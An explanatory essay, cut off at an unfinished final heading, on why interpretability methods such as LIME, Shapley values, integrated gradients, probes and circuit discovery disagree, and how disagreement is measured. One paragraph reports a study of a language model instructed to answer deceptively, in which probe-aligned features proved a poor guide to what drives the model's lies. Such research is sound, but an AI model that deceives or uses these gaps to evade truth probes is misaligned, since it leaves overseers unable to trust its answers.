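# Judging the quality of interpretability methods when they disagree

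## What interpretability methods produce and what is asked of them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. This is difficult because nobody writes the model's rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, and the finished weights have no labels. An interpretability method takes a trained model and returns an explanation of its behaviour, such as a ranking of the words in a prompt, a diagram of internal parts or a plain English sentence.

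People want explanations for practical reasons, such as finding faults that test accuracy hides. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate on test cases from the same source, but a list of the inputs behind a single prediction would reveal the ID number. However, two methods applied to the same model and output often give different explanations, and the scores used to rank the methods also conflict. Anyone who relies on an explanation therefore has to judge between methods, and the first step is to see what each one returns.

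A standard test case is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A language model should continue it with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include the sentence in *MIB*, their benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards but still popular for this kind of work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) notes that the task is easy to score because the correct answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), and that researchers can vary the names and places within fixed templates.

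The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The usual measure of behaviour on this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Scores for the words of the input

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. Here the features are the thirteen words. Three methods dominate the literature.

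- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original.
- Shapley values, an idea from game theory, add the words one at a time in every possible order and give each word its average effect on the output at the moment it enters.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way.

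For the apple sentence any of the three might return "Mary" +2.0, the second "John" +1.4, the first "John" −0.3 and "store" +0.1, with the remaining words near zero (invented numbers). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and Shapley values share one form:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the output with all words absent, and φᵢ is the score of word i. The sum is exact for Shapley values. Integrated gradients scores also sum exactly, to the output on the real input minus the output on the reference input.

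"Mary" is the right answer here because "John" occurs twice. That is a fact about a pair of words, so a list of single words leaves it out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs, and such a method could rank the two occurrences of "John" first.

### Activations, and what methods read from them

Attribution scores concern the input, while the other families of methods deal with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Every word position has its own list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. At the second "John", the list may come to hold both the name and some trace of its earlier occurrence. Anyone with the weights can record these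 numbers, but they are unlabeled, and methods differ in how they try to label them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen concept from the activations. Here, the researcher would label many sentences by whether the giver's name is a repeat, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart using the activations at that position. For the apple sentence, it might return "repeat, 97%" (an invented figure). This result would show that the information is present in a readable form but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, not that the model depends on it to produce its output.

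Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept beforehand. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a few active features from a large learned set. For the final word "to", it would return the index numbers of a few features and how strongly each is active. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and labels it, perhaps as "name that has already appeared". Either the decomposition into features or the labels can be wrong.

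### Changing activations: ablation and patching

Reading activations does not show which of them produce the output. To find out, researchers intervene by changing an input or an activation and observing what happens to the output.

Ablation is an intervention that removes the information a component carries. The crudest version sets the output of an attention head to zero. But zero has no special meaning in the rest of the network, and later components may rely on the head's usual output, so many researchers substitute an average instead. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". This average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes which name it is. Many other variants exist, including one that substitutes a value from another input.

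That last variant is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) reduces it to two prompts and three runs of the model, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a fuller recipe. On the apple sentence it goes like this:

1. Choose an altered sentence that differs in one respect and calls for another answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which should end in "John".
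2. Run the model on the altered sentence and save one activation, say the output of a single attention head at the final word.
3. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
4. Run the original sentence again, overwrite that head's output with the saved value, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
5. Compare the logit differences, then repeat for other heads, layers and word positions.

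Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the original sentence and −3 on the altered one, and the patch lowers it from +3 to +1 (all invented numbers). The patch has moved the output by 2 out of a possible 6, so this head carries a good part of what distinguishes the two sentences. This experiment tests whether the model needs the head's original output to keep "Mary", while copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether that output is enough to bring "Mary" back.

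Patching is more selective than setting a head to zero. The two sentences share their grammar, their store and their apple, so a head that handles only those has almost the same output in both runs, and swapping one output for the other has little effect. Zeroing the head would remove everything it carries. However, a patching result applies only to the difference between the chosen sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda list alterations for a similar sentence, and four of them are adapted to the apple sentence below.

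| Altered sentence | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | The giver | Where the model represents the recipient's name and position |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | The two names trade places throughout | The recipient's name, but not the position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |
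| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to | Every name | All components relevant to the task |

### Circuits, proposed algorithms and accounts in words

Researchers also use interventions to build larger explanations, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Wang and colleagues used a form of patching to work backwards from the output and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of the classes provide most of the explanation. "Duplicate token heads" at the second "John" attend to the first and register the repetition. "S-inhibition heads", active at the final word, then reduce the attention that the next group, the "name mover heads", gives to "John". The name mover heads copy the name they still attend to, "Mary". In ordinary language, the circuit finds the names,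 drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It explains how the model handles a whole class of sentences, while an attribution list covers one output.

Alignment instead starts with an algorithm that the researcher writes down with named variables. The researcher then looks for activations in the model that play the same role as each variable. For this task, Mueller and colleagues used two variables, the subject's identity ("John") and its position among the two names (second). To test an alignment, they set one variable to the value it would have on an altered sentence and work out what the algorithm now predicts. They then patch in the corresponding activations from the model's run on the altered sentence and compare the model's output with the algorithm's prediction. A close match counts in favour of the alignment. The finished explanation matches each variable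 to a place in the model. One of theirs places the subject's position in three heads of GPT-2 small and its identity in a fourth.

Another family of methods produces text. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions work that patches a hidden representation into a model and lets the model generate readable text from it. To give an invented example, the text for the activation at the second "John" might be "John, who has already appeared". This differs from asking a model why it wrote "Mary", or reading the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Sun also counts both of those as forms of explanation, but cautions that coherent reasoning may be a justification after the fact.

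### Faithfulness and the missing answer

The main requirement for all these products is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what actually produces the model's behaviour. Users may also want other things, such as stability or practical help. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Confusing the two is particularly dangerous, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation can be worse than one that looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but does not reflect how the model reached that prediction.

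An explanation can look right without showing how the model got its answer. In the apple sentence, highlighting "Mary" and the second "John" looks right because a human reader would solve the problem with those words. But a model that always repeated the first name in the text would also answer "Mary". Swapping the names in the opening clause would expose this shortcut, because the right answer would still be "Mary" but the model would answer "John". Other differences inside the model never affect its answers.

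To check an explanation directly, an evaluator would need a correct account of the model's computation that a person can follow. Anyone who holds the weights can repeat every multiplication, but nobody has a correct translation of those multiplications into such an account. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to test against, except when researchers have deliberately built a known behaviour into a model.

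Without a known correct answer, it is also hard to tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or the method. Suppose an attribution method gives a high score to "store". The model may really rely on that word, or the method may have made an error. Deleting "store" to find out produces a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, which could change the output by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate these possibilities, so they turned to axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have.

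Most researchers still test faithfulness, using proxies, which are measurable properties that a faithful explanation should have. Sun notes that each proxy depends on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness. In work on circuits, "faithfulness" has a narrower meaning. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define it as the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's performance, which researchers usually measure by ablating the rest of the model. Mueller and colleagues found that even this narrower use covers two aims. Some studies look for the parts that help the model do the task, while others look for every part that has an effect, including parts that hinder the model.

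An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it must depart from the model somewhere and cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than as a yes or no.

### Three things that can conflict

"The methods disagree" can describe three different situations, and the evidence needed to settle them differs.

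Two explanations of the same output can conflict even if neither method has malfunctioned. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the reference input, and they are 1 and 3 in the real input, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients raises both numbers together. The first number is always the smaller, so it alone determines the output and gets a score of 1, while the second gets 0. Shapley values change the numbers one at a time, and the output rises only when the second change is made. Each number is changed second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a score of ½. Both methods' scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

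Two methods can disagree across many cases. A single disagreement on the apple sentence is weak evidence of how often LIME and integrated gradients disagree in general, because they might pick the same top word in 900 of 1,000 similar sentences (an invented figure) or in almost none. The method that is better on average may also be worse on a particular input, which matters to a judge deciding one defendant's case and much less to a developer choosing a tool.

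Two quality scores can conflict even when everyone agrees on what the explanations are. For example, a sentence may contain two words, either of which is enough for the model's answer, and an explanation may list only one of them. One common score is computed by deleting the listed word and checking whether the answer changes. The explanation fails this test because the other word is enough to keep the answer the same. Another score is computed by keeping only the listed word and checking whether the answer stays the same, and the explanation passes. Computing both scores more precisely would not remove this conflict, because the first measures whether the word is necessary for the answer and the second measures whether it is sufficient.

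## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same output can differ in several ways at once, so an evaluator first has to decide what counts as disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that conflicting explanations are often the first practical problem users meet, and credits Krishna and colleagues (2022) with formalising it as the "disagreement problem". Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what made them think two explanations disagreed. The data scientists cited differences in the top features, in the order and sign of those features, and in how particular features of interest compared with each other. Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers.

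All six measures ignore the raw scores because different methods use different units. The plain gradient, one of the simplest attribution methods, is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Shapley values divide up a difference in output among the features. If a lender starts recording income in thousands of dollars rather than dollars, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger, while its Shapley value stays the same. Subtracting one method's score from the other's would therefore mostly measure the choice of units. Ranks and signs are easier to compare, although a change of units can still move a feature up when features are ranked by gradient.

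### Six measures on one loan application

Suppose two methods explain a model's score for a loan application (all numbers are invented). Each method's features are ranked by the absolute value of their attributions.

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.4 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Age | +0.2 | 3 | +0.1 | 4 |
| Savings | +0.1 | 4 | +0.2 | 3 |

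Four of the measures use only the top k features of each explanation. For example, with k = 3, method A's top features are income, debt and age, and method B's are debt, income and savings.

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain. Both contain income and debt, so it is 2/3.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same sign. Debt qualifies and income does not, so it is 1/3.
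- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. Income and debt have swapped places, so it is 0.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign, so it is also 0.

The other two measures compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses, here all four. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. The coefficient is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Each feature's two ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Four features make six pairs, and the methods disagree on the order of income and debt and on the order of age and savings, so the agreement is 4/6.

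The same two explanations score from 0 to 0.67, depending on the measure. The applicant would probably care most that income helped according to method A and hurt according to method B, and only sign agreement and signed rank agreement can reflect that. A single measure can also be computed in different ways. For example, the rank correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if the features were ranked by signed score, from most positive to most negative.

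The highest of these numbers is also less impressive than it looks, because an agreement score means little without the score expected by chance. Any two sets of three features out of four share at least two, so the lowest possible feature agreement here is 2/3, and two random sets would average 3/4. Unrelated rankings average 0 on rank correlation and 1/2 on pairwise rank agreement.

Later measures are less strict about exact positions. Krishna and colleagues added a weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for positions that are close but not identical and scores the loan example 4/9 instead of 0. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that score training documents instead of input features. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives the top of the list the most weight, alongside Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's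 τ (pairwise agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, which gives 1/3 for the loan example). It also tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Two methods might do well on that test even if their overall rankings differ.

### What Krishna and colleagues found

Twenty-one of the 25 data scientists interviewed had met disagreeing explanations in their work. To see how often this happens, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to four datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), change the input and observe the output. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input value, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at points around the input. Versions of the paper differ in some counts, such as whether there were six or eight predictive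 models. The results below follow the latest version, whose abstract gives six.

The first dataset was COMPAS, which describes 4,937 defendants by seven features, including age and number of prior crimes. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it compared the top five of only seven features, so it could not fall below 0.6. The plain gradient, for example, consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and consistently disagreed with integrated gradients.

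Disagreement was worse on news articles, where every word is a feature. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient times input reached 0.61, well above the 0.25 or so expected by chance.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large image regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the difference, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feature size from the effect of method.

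More random sampling would probably not have removed the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values. They found similar or stronger disagreement for neural networks than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The effect of the number of features was less clear. The German Credit dataset, with 20 features, showed more disagreement than COMPAS, but disagreement did not change drastically in further tests with up to 128 features.

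### How practitioners settle disagreements

In a separate online study, 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom each pair of methods' rankings correlated best, so typical cases would presumably have shown more disagreement.

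Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, and gradient times input in only 7.0% of its own. The most common reasons (33%) concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. In another 32% of reasons, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Matching intuition only tests whether an explanation is plausible, and none of these reasons involves checking the model itself.

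Their accounts of everyday work were similar. Of the 19 practitioners who answered, 14 had observed disagreements. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of resolving the disagreements. Only two proposed measuring something like fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore describes 12 people. The sample is small, but *XALIGN* (2026), which proposes visual tools for comparing explanations, still says users lack streamlined ways to understand such differences.

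### Newer measurements

Researchers have since measured disagreement in much larger models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared ways of selecting neurons to switch off in two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together. When each method selected 30% of the neurons, the attribution methods had an average index of about 0.63 to 0.68, which means they shared nearly 80% of their selections. Random selections would have an index of about 0.18.

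Agreement is only informative if the two explanations are independent. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compared a language model's ranking of clinical features with SHAP scores for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. Because the explanations come from different models, a low score need not count against either one. With worked examples in the prompt, the top feature matched in 1% of cases. When the language model also received SHAP information, the figure rose to 82%, which is unsurprising because its ranking was no longer independent of the SHAP scores.

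### Comparing circuits by the edges they share

The Jaccard index is also the usual way to compare circuits. The items are normally edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Suppose one circuit has four edges, another has six, and they share three. Together they contain seven different edges, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

This index depends heavily on the relative sizes of the two circuits. The 0.43 doesn't show that three quarters of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one, and a ten-edge circuit contained in a hundred-edge circuit would score just 0.1. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits for individual prompts had an average index of around 0.3 with the circuit for the general capability, yet 30–50% of their edges also appeared in it.

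Accounting for chance can also change which model's circuits seem to agree more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models using ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. When they repeated the extraction under the same conditions with fresh samples of words, the circuits had an average index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. But ACDC kept about 31% of all edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest, so random circuits of those sizes would score about 0.18 and 0.01. The largest model's index is therefore a larger multiple of the chance score.

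These repeated runs also give a baseline for comparing methods. In the same study, circuits from two faster methods, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients, had an index of 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's circuits, where 1 is perfect agreement. Circuits from different ACDC runs often did not match each other much better, so some of the disagreement between methods may be ordinary variation between runs.

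Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They resampled the input data 100 times, reran the procedure each time, and found an average index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, which in one case produced an index of 0.071 on the task from the apple sentence. The two circuits had six and nine edges and shared only one. But each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so both were poor explanations and their disagreement is not very informative.

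A better example comes from another of their three tasks, in which the model has to complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. Two settings of the same method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, for an index of 0.086. Both circuits matched the full model's answer on about 80% of inputs. Because the circuits differ in size, the index could be at most 0.36, but they are still mostly different, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

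A high index can be just as misleading. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could score perfectly by returning the same circuit every time, whatever the task. In *MINAR* (2026), a study of networks trained to run algorithms such as finding the shortest path, one method returns identical circuits for every task because it ranks edges only by the size of their weights. For its other methods, *MINAR* uses a weighted Jaccard index, in which edges with larger weights count for more. This weighting could help distinguish disagreement over a circuit's main connections from disagreement over minor ones.

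Low overlap does not show that two circuits describe different mechanisms. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the information that "John" has already appeared, and either head is enough for the model to answer "Mary". A method that removes edges one at a time can drop the first head's edge because the second head is enough, but it must then keep the second head's edge. If it tests the edges in the opposite order, it keeps the first head's edge instead. The two circuits differ, although the model and its mechanism are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that small differences in the input can change which edges are kept in such cases, and their tests found no reliable evidence that the differing circuits did different computations. Méloux and colleagues add that some of the variation may come from limited data or approximation error, which better estimates could reduce.

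High overlap also does not show that two circuits work in the same way. Two circuits of 100 edges each might share 99 of them, but if the remaining edge in one circuit is the only edge that carries the name "Mary" to the output, that circuit will complete the apple sentence and the other will fail.

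## Checking whether the methods answer the same question

When two explanations disagree, the cause may lie in the data, the methods, the model or the wording of the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, separates four ways for an interpretability result to fail:

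- Estimation error: a different random seed, data sample or setting would give a different explanation.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the method measures one quantity, and the researcher draws a conclusion about another.

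The same list can help diagnose a disagreement. Repeating a method on fresh data reveals estimation error, which is how Méloux and colleagues found so much variation between circuits, but more data cannot settle a disagreement between two methods that measure different things. It makes sense to check for misspecification and mismatched claims before non-identifiability, which concerns conflicts that remain once both methods address the same question.

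*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes every method by three choices: the questions about the model that an explanation should answer, the form the explanation may take, and how to measure error. For a probe, the question is which label goes with a set of activations, the explanation is a simple classifier, and the errors are wrong labels. For a circuit, the question is what the model outputs after a researcher ablates everything outside it, the explanation is a set of components and connections, and the error is the difference between that output and the full model's. A probe and a circuit for the apple sentence therefore differ in all three choices.

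### One function, several correct answers

Attribution methods can disagree even when they score the same inputs of a function that everyone understands. Take the volume of a box with a square base:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂²

Here x₁ is the height and x₂ is the side of the base. A box with height 3 and side 2 has a volume of 12, and the methods give these scores for the two dimensions:

| Method | Reference input | Height | Side |
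|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Setting one input to zero | None | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 2) | 12 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (0, 2) | 12 | 0 |

Integrated gradients from (0, 0) grows the box proportionally, so a fraction t of the way along the path, its height is 3t and its side is 2t. The volume's rate of change with height is x₂², or 4t², which averages 4/3 along the path. Multiplying by the height of 3 gives the height a credit of 4. The rate of change with the side is 2x₁x₂, or 12t², which averages 4, and multiplying by the side of 2 gives the side a credit of 8. The side gets twice the credit because the volume formula multiplies by it twice.

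Shapley values split the volume equally, as they did with the smaller of two numbers, because whichever dimension is set second again adds all 12. Setting one input to zero measures how much volume would disappear without that dimension, which is 12 in both cases. These scores can add up to 24 because they are not shares of a total.

With a reference input of (0, 2), the starting shape has zero height but already has the right base. Only the height changes, so both methods give the height all the credit. Every row of the table is correct for the question it addresses.

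Changing the reference input can even reverse an attribution's sign. In the earlier loan example, method A gave the applicant's income +0.5 and method B gave it −0.3. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 of income and the applicant earns $50,000. Method A would give +0.5 if it compared the applicant with someone who has no income, and method B would give −0.3 if it compared them with an average applicant who earns $80,000. On these assumptions, the two methods agree completely about how the model treats income.

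### When no explanation of the permitted form fits

The box also illustrates misspecification. An attribution list gives each input a separate score, but neither dimension produces any volume without the other. Setting each dimension either to zero or to its real value gives four boxes, with volumes 0, 0, 0 and 12. An additive explanation has to predict all four volumes from a starting value plus a score for the height and a score for the side. The best fit is a starting value of −3 and two scores of 6, which predicts −3, 3, 3 and 9. Each prediction is off by 3, and any other choice of starting value and scores is off by more than 3 on at least one box.

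*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the residual risk, its term for the average error that remains under the best permitted explanation. When this error is high, methods may disagree only because they divide a joint effect differently. The volume of 12 belongs to height and side together, and integrated gradients and Shapley values merely have different rules for dividing it. Instead of choosing between the rules, an evaluator could allow scores for pairs. A score of 12 for height and side together fits all four boxes exactly.

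### Attribution methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out the different questions behind eight attribution methods. They showed that each method replaces the model f, near the input of interest, with a linear model g that multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are the explanation. Each method chooses the g that minimises

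the average of loss(f, g) over altered versions of the input

The methods differ in which altered versions they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error (the loss). Some losses compare the outputs of f and g, while others compare their gradients.

| Method | Altered versions of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every feature | Gradients |
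| Plain gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise added to every feature | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a number close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Sets of features zeroed, with LIME's weighting | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets of features zeroed, with Shapley weighting | Outputs |
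| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

This helps explain why Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with integrated gradients. The plain gradient is SmoothGrad with the noise set to zero. Han and colleagues saw the same division when they explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life expectancy data. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations, and the other five methods formed a second group.

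A linear model shows how the groups differ. Suppose a model computes 2a + 10b, and the input is a = 30 and b = 1. The plain gradient returns the weights, 2 and 10, so b ranks first. Integrated gradients from a reference of zero returns each weight multiplied by its input, 60 and 10, so a ranks first. There is no misspecification or sampling error here. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of adding one unit to an input, while integrated gradients measures how much the input's present value contributes to the output.

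Han and colleagues propose choosing between the methods by a rule that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. On continuous data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five return weights multiplied by inputs. For inputs that can only be present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, since adding continuous noise to such inputs makes no sense. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know the weights, but it would lead to the wrong method for an applicant who asks how much of her score came from her income, because she needs the weight multiplied by the income.

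They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best linear explanation available. For any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. Otherwise, no explanation can be best everywhere. The result is weaker than its name suggests, because the proof builds the second neighbourhood to include an input where the explanation fails, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone.

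In their experiments, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how far the life expectancy network's prediction moved. Smaller movements meant that the method had correctly identified unimportant features. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The choice of test therefore largely determines which methods score best. Six methods fall outside the framework, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which are both popular for images.

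All eight methods describe the model only in some neighbourhood of one input, but people often want to draw broader conclusions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can learn nothing about a model's decision rule from a single local explanation without a guarantee that the rule is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. For example, an applicant with a score of +0.5 for income cannot conclude that earning slightly more would help, because the model might penalise incomes just above hers.

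### Information a model contains and information it uses

The same mismatch is common in work on activations. A probe tests whether a concept can be decoded from the activations, while an ablation tests whether the output depends on it. A probe can therefore find a concept even when removing it doesn't change the output.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Suppose the correct label Z is 0 or 1, and the model's final activation equals Z. The model gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Label 0 always has the higher score, so the model's answer never depends on Z. A probe could still read Z perfectly from the activation, or even from label 1's score.

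Something similar happens in language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials that the model had answered incorrectly. The probe still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, or 37 times as often as chance. Someone who saw only the probe's result might conclude that the model could do the task.

A probe might succeed even when the model does not use the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the concept, such as word frequency in place of part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. Some of what a probe reads may also have just been carried along from the input. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the full input determines a deterministic model's activations, so an activation cannot contain information that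 the input lacked.

Information can be decodable from an activation without affecting the model's answer, and the reverse can also happen. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer (a model that divides an image into patches) trained to count squares and rectangles. They probed individual patches for the total count and used activation patching, which here meant copying activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, probes could not read the count accurately from a patch containing an object. But copying that patch's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch it replaced already contained the same object. In the final layers, probes read the count from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect.

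The model also has a summary token that collects information about the whole image. Probes could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the model is still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite whatever a researcher had copied there. The study tested one model on artificial images and used only linear probes, so information that looked hard to read may have been present in a more complicated form.

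Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing truth probe, decomposed the activations into sparse autoencoder features, and ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would have produced fewer than one. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

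Those figures overstate the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe's own features flipped 8.5%, considerably more than the 1.0% for random ones. The researchers had also selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which gave those features an advantage. Still, the experiment shows that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to how much the model relies on that feature.

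Researchers can bring the two questions closer together by removing the information a probe reads and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari and colleagues credit this approach, called amnesic probing, to Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task. The removal has to be complete, or the model may use what remains, and it has to leave unrelated information unchanged. Ablations also differ from one another, because the choice of replacement value changes what a circuit has to do.

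### Explanatory pluralism and its limit

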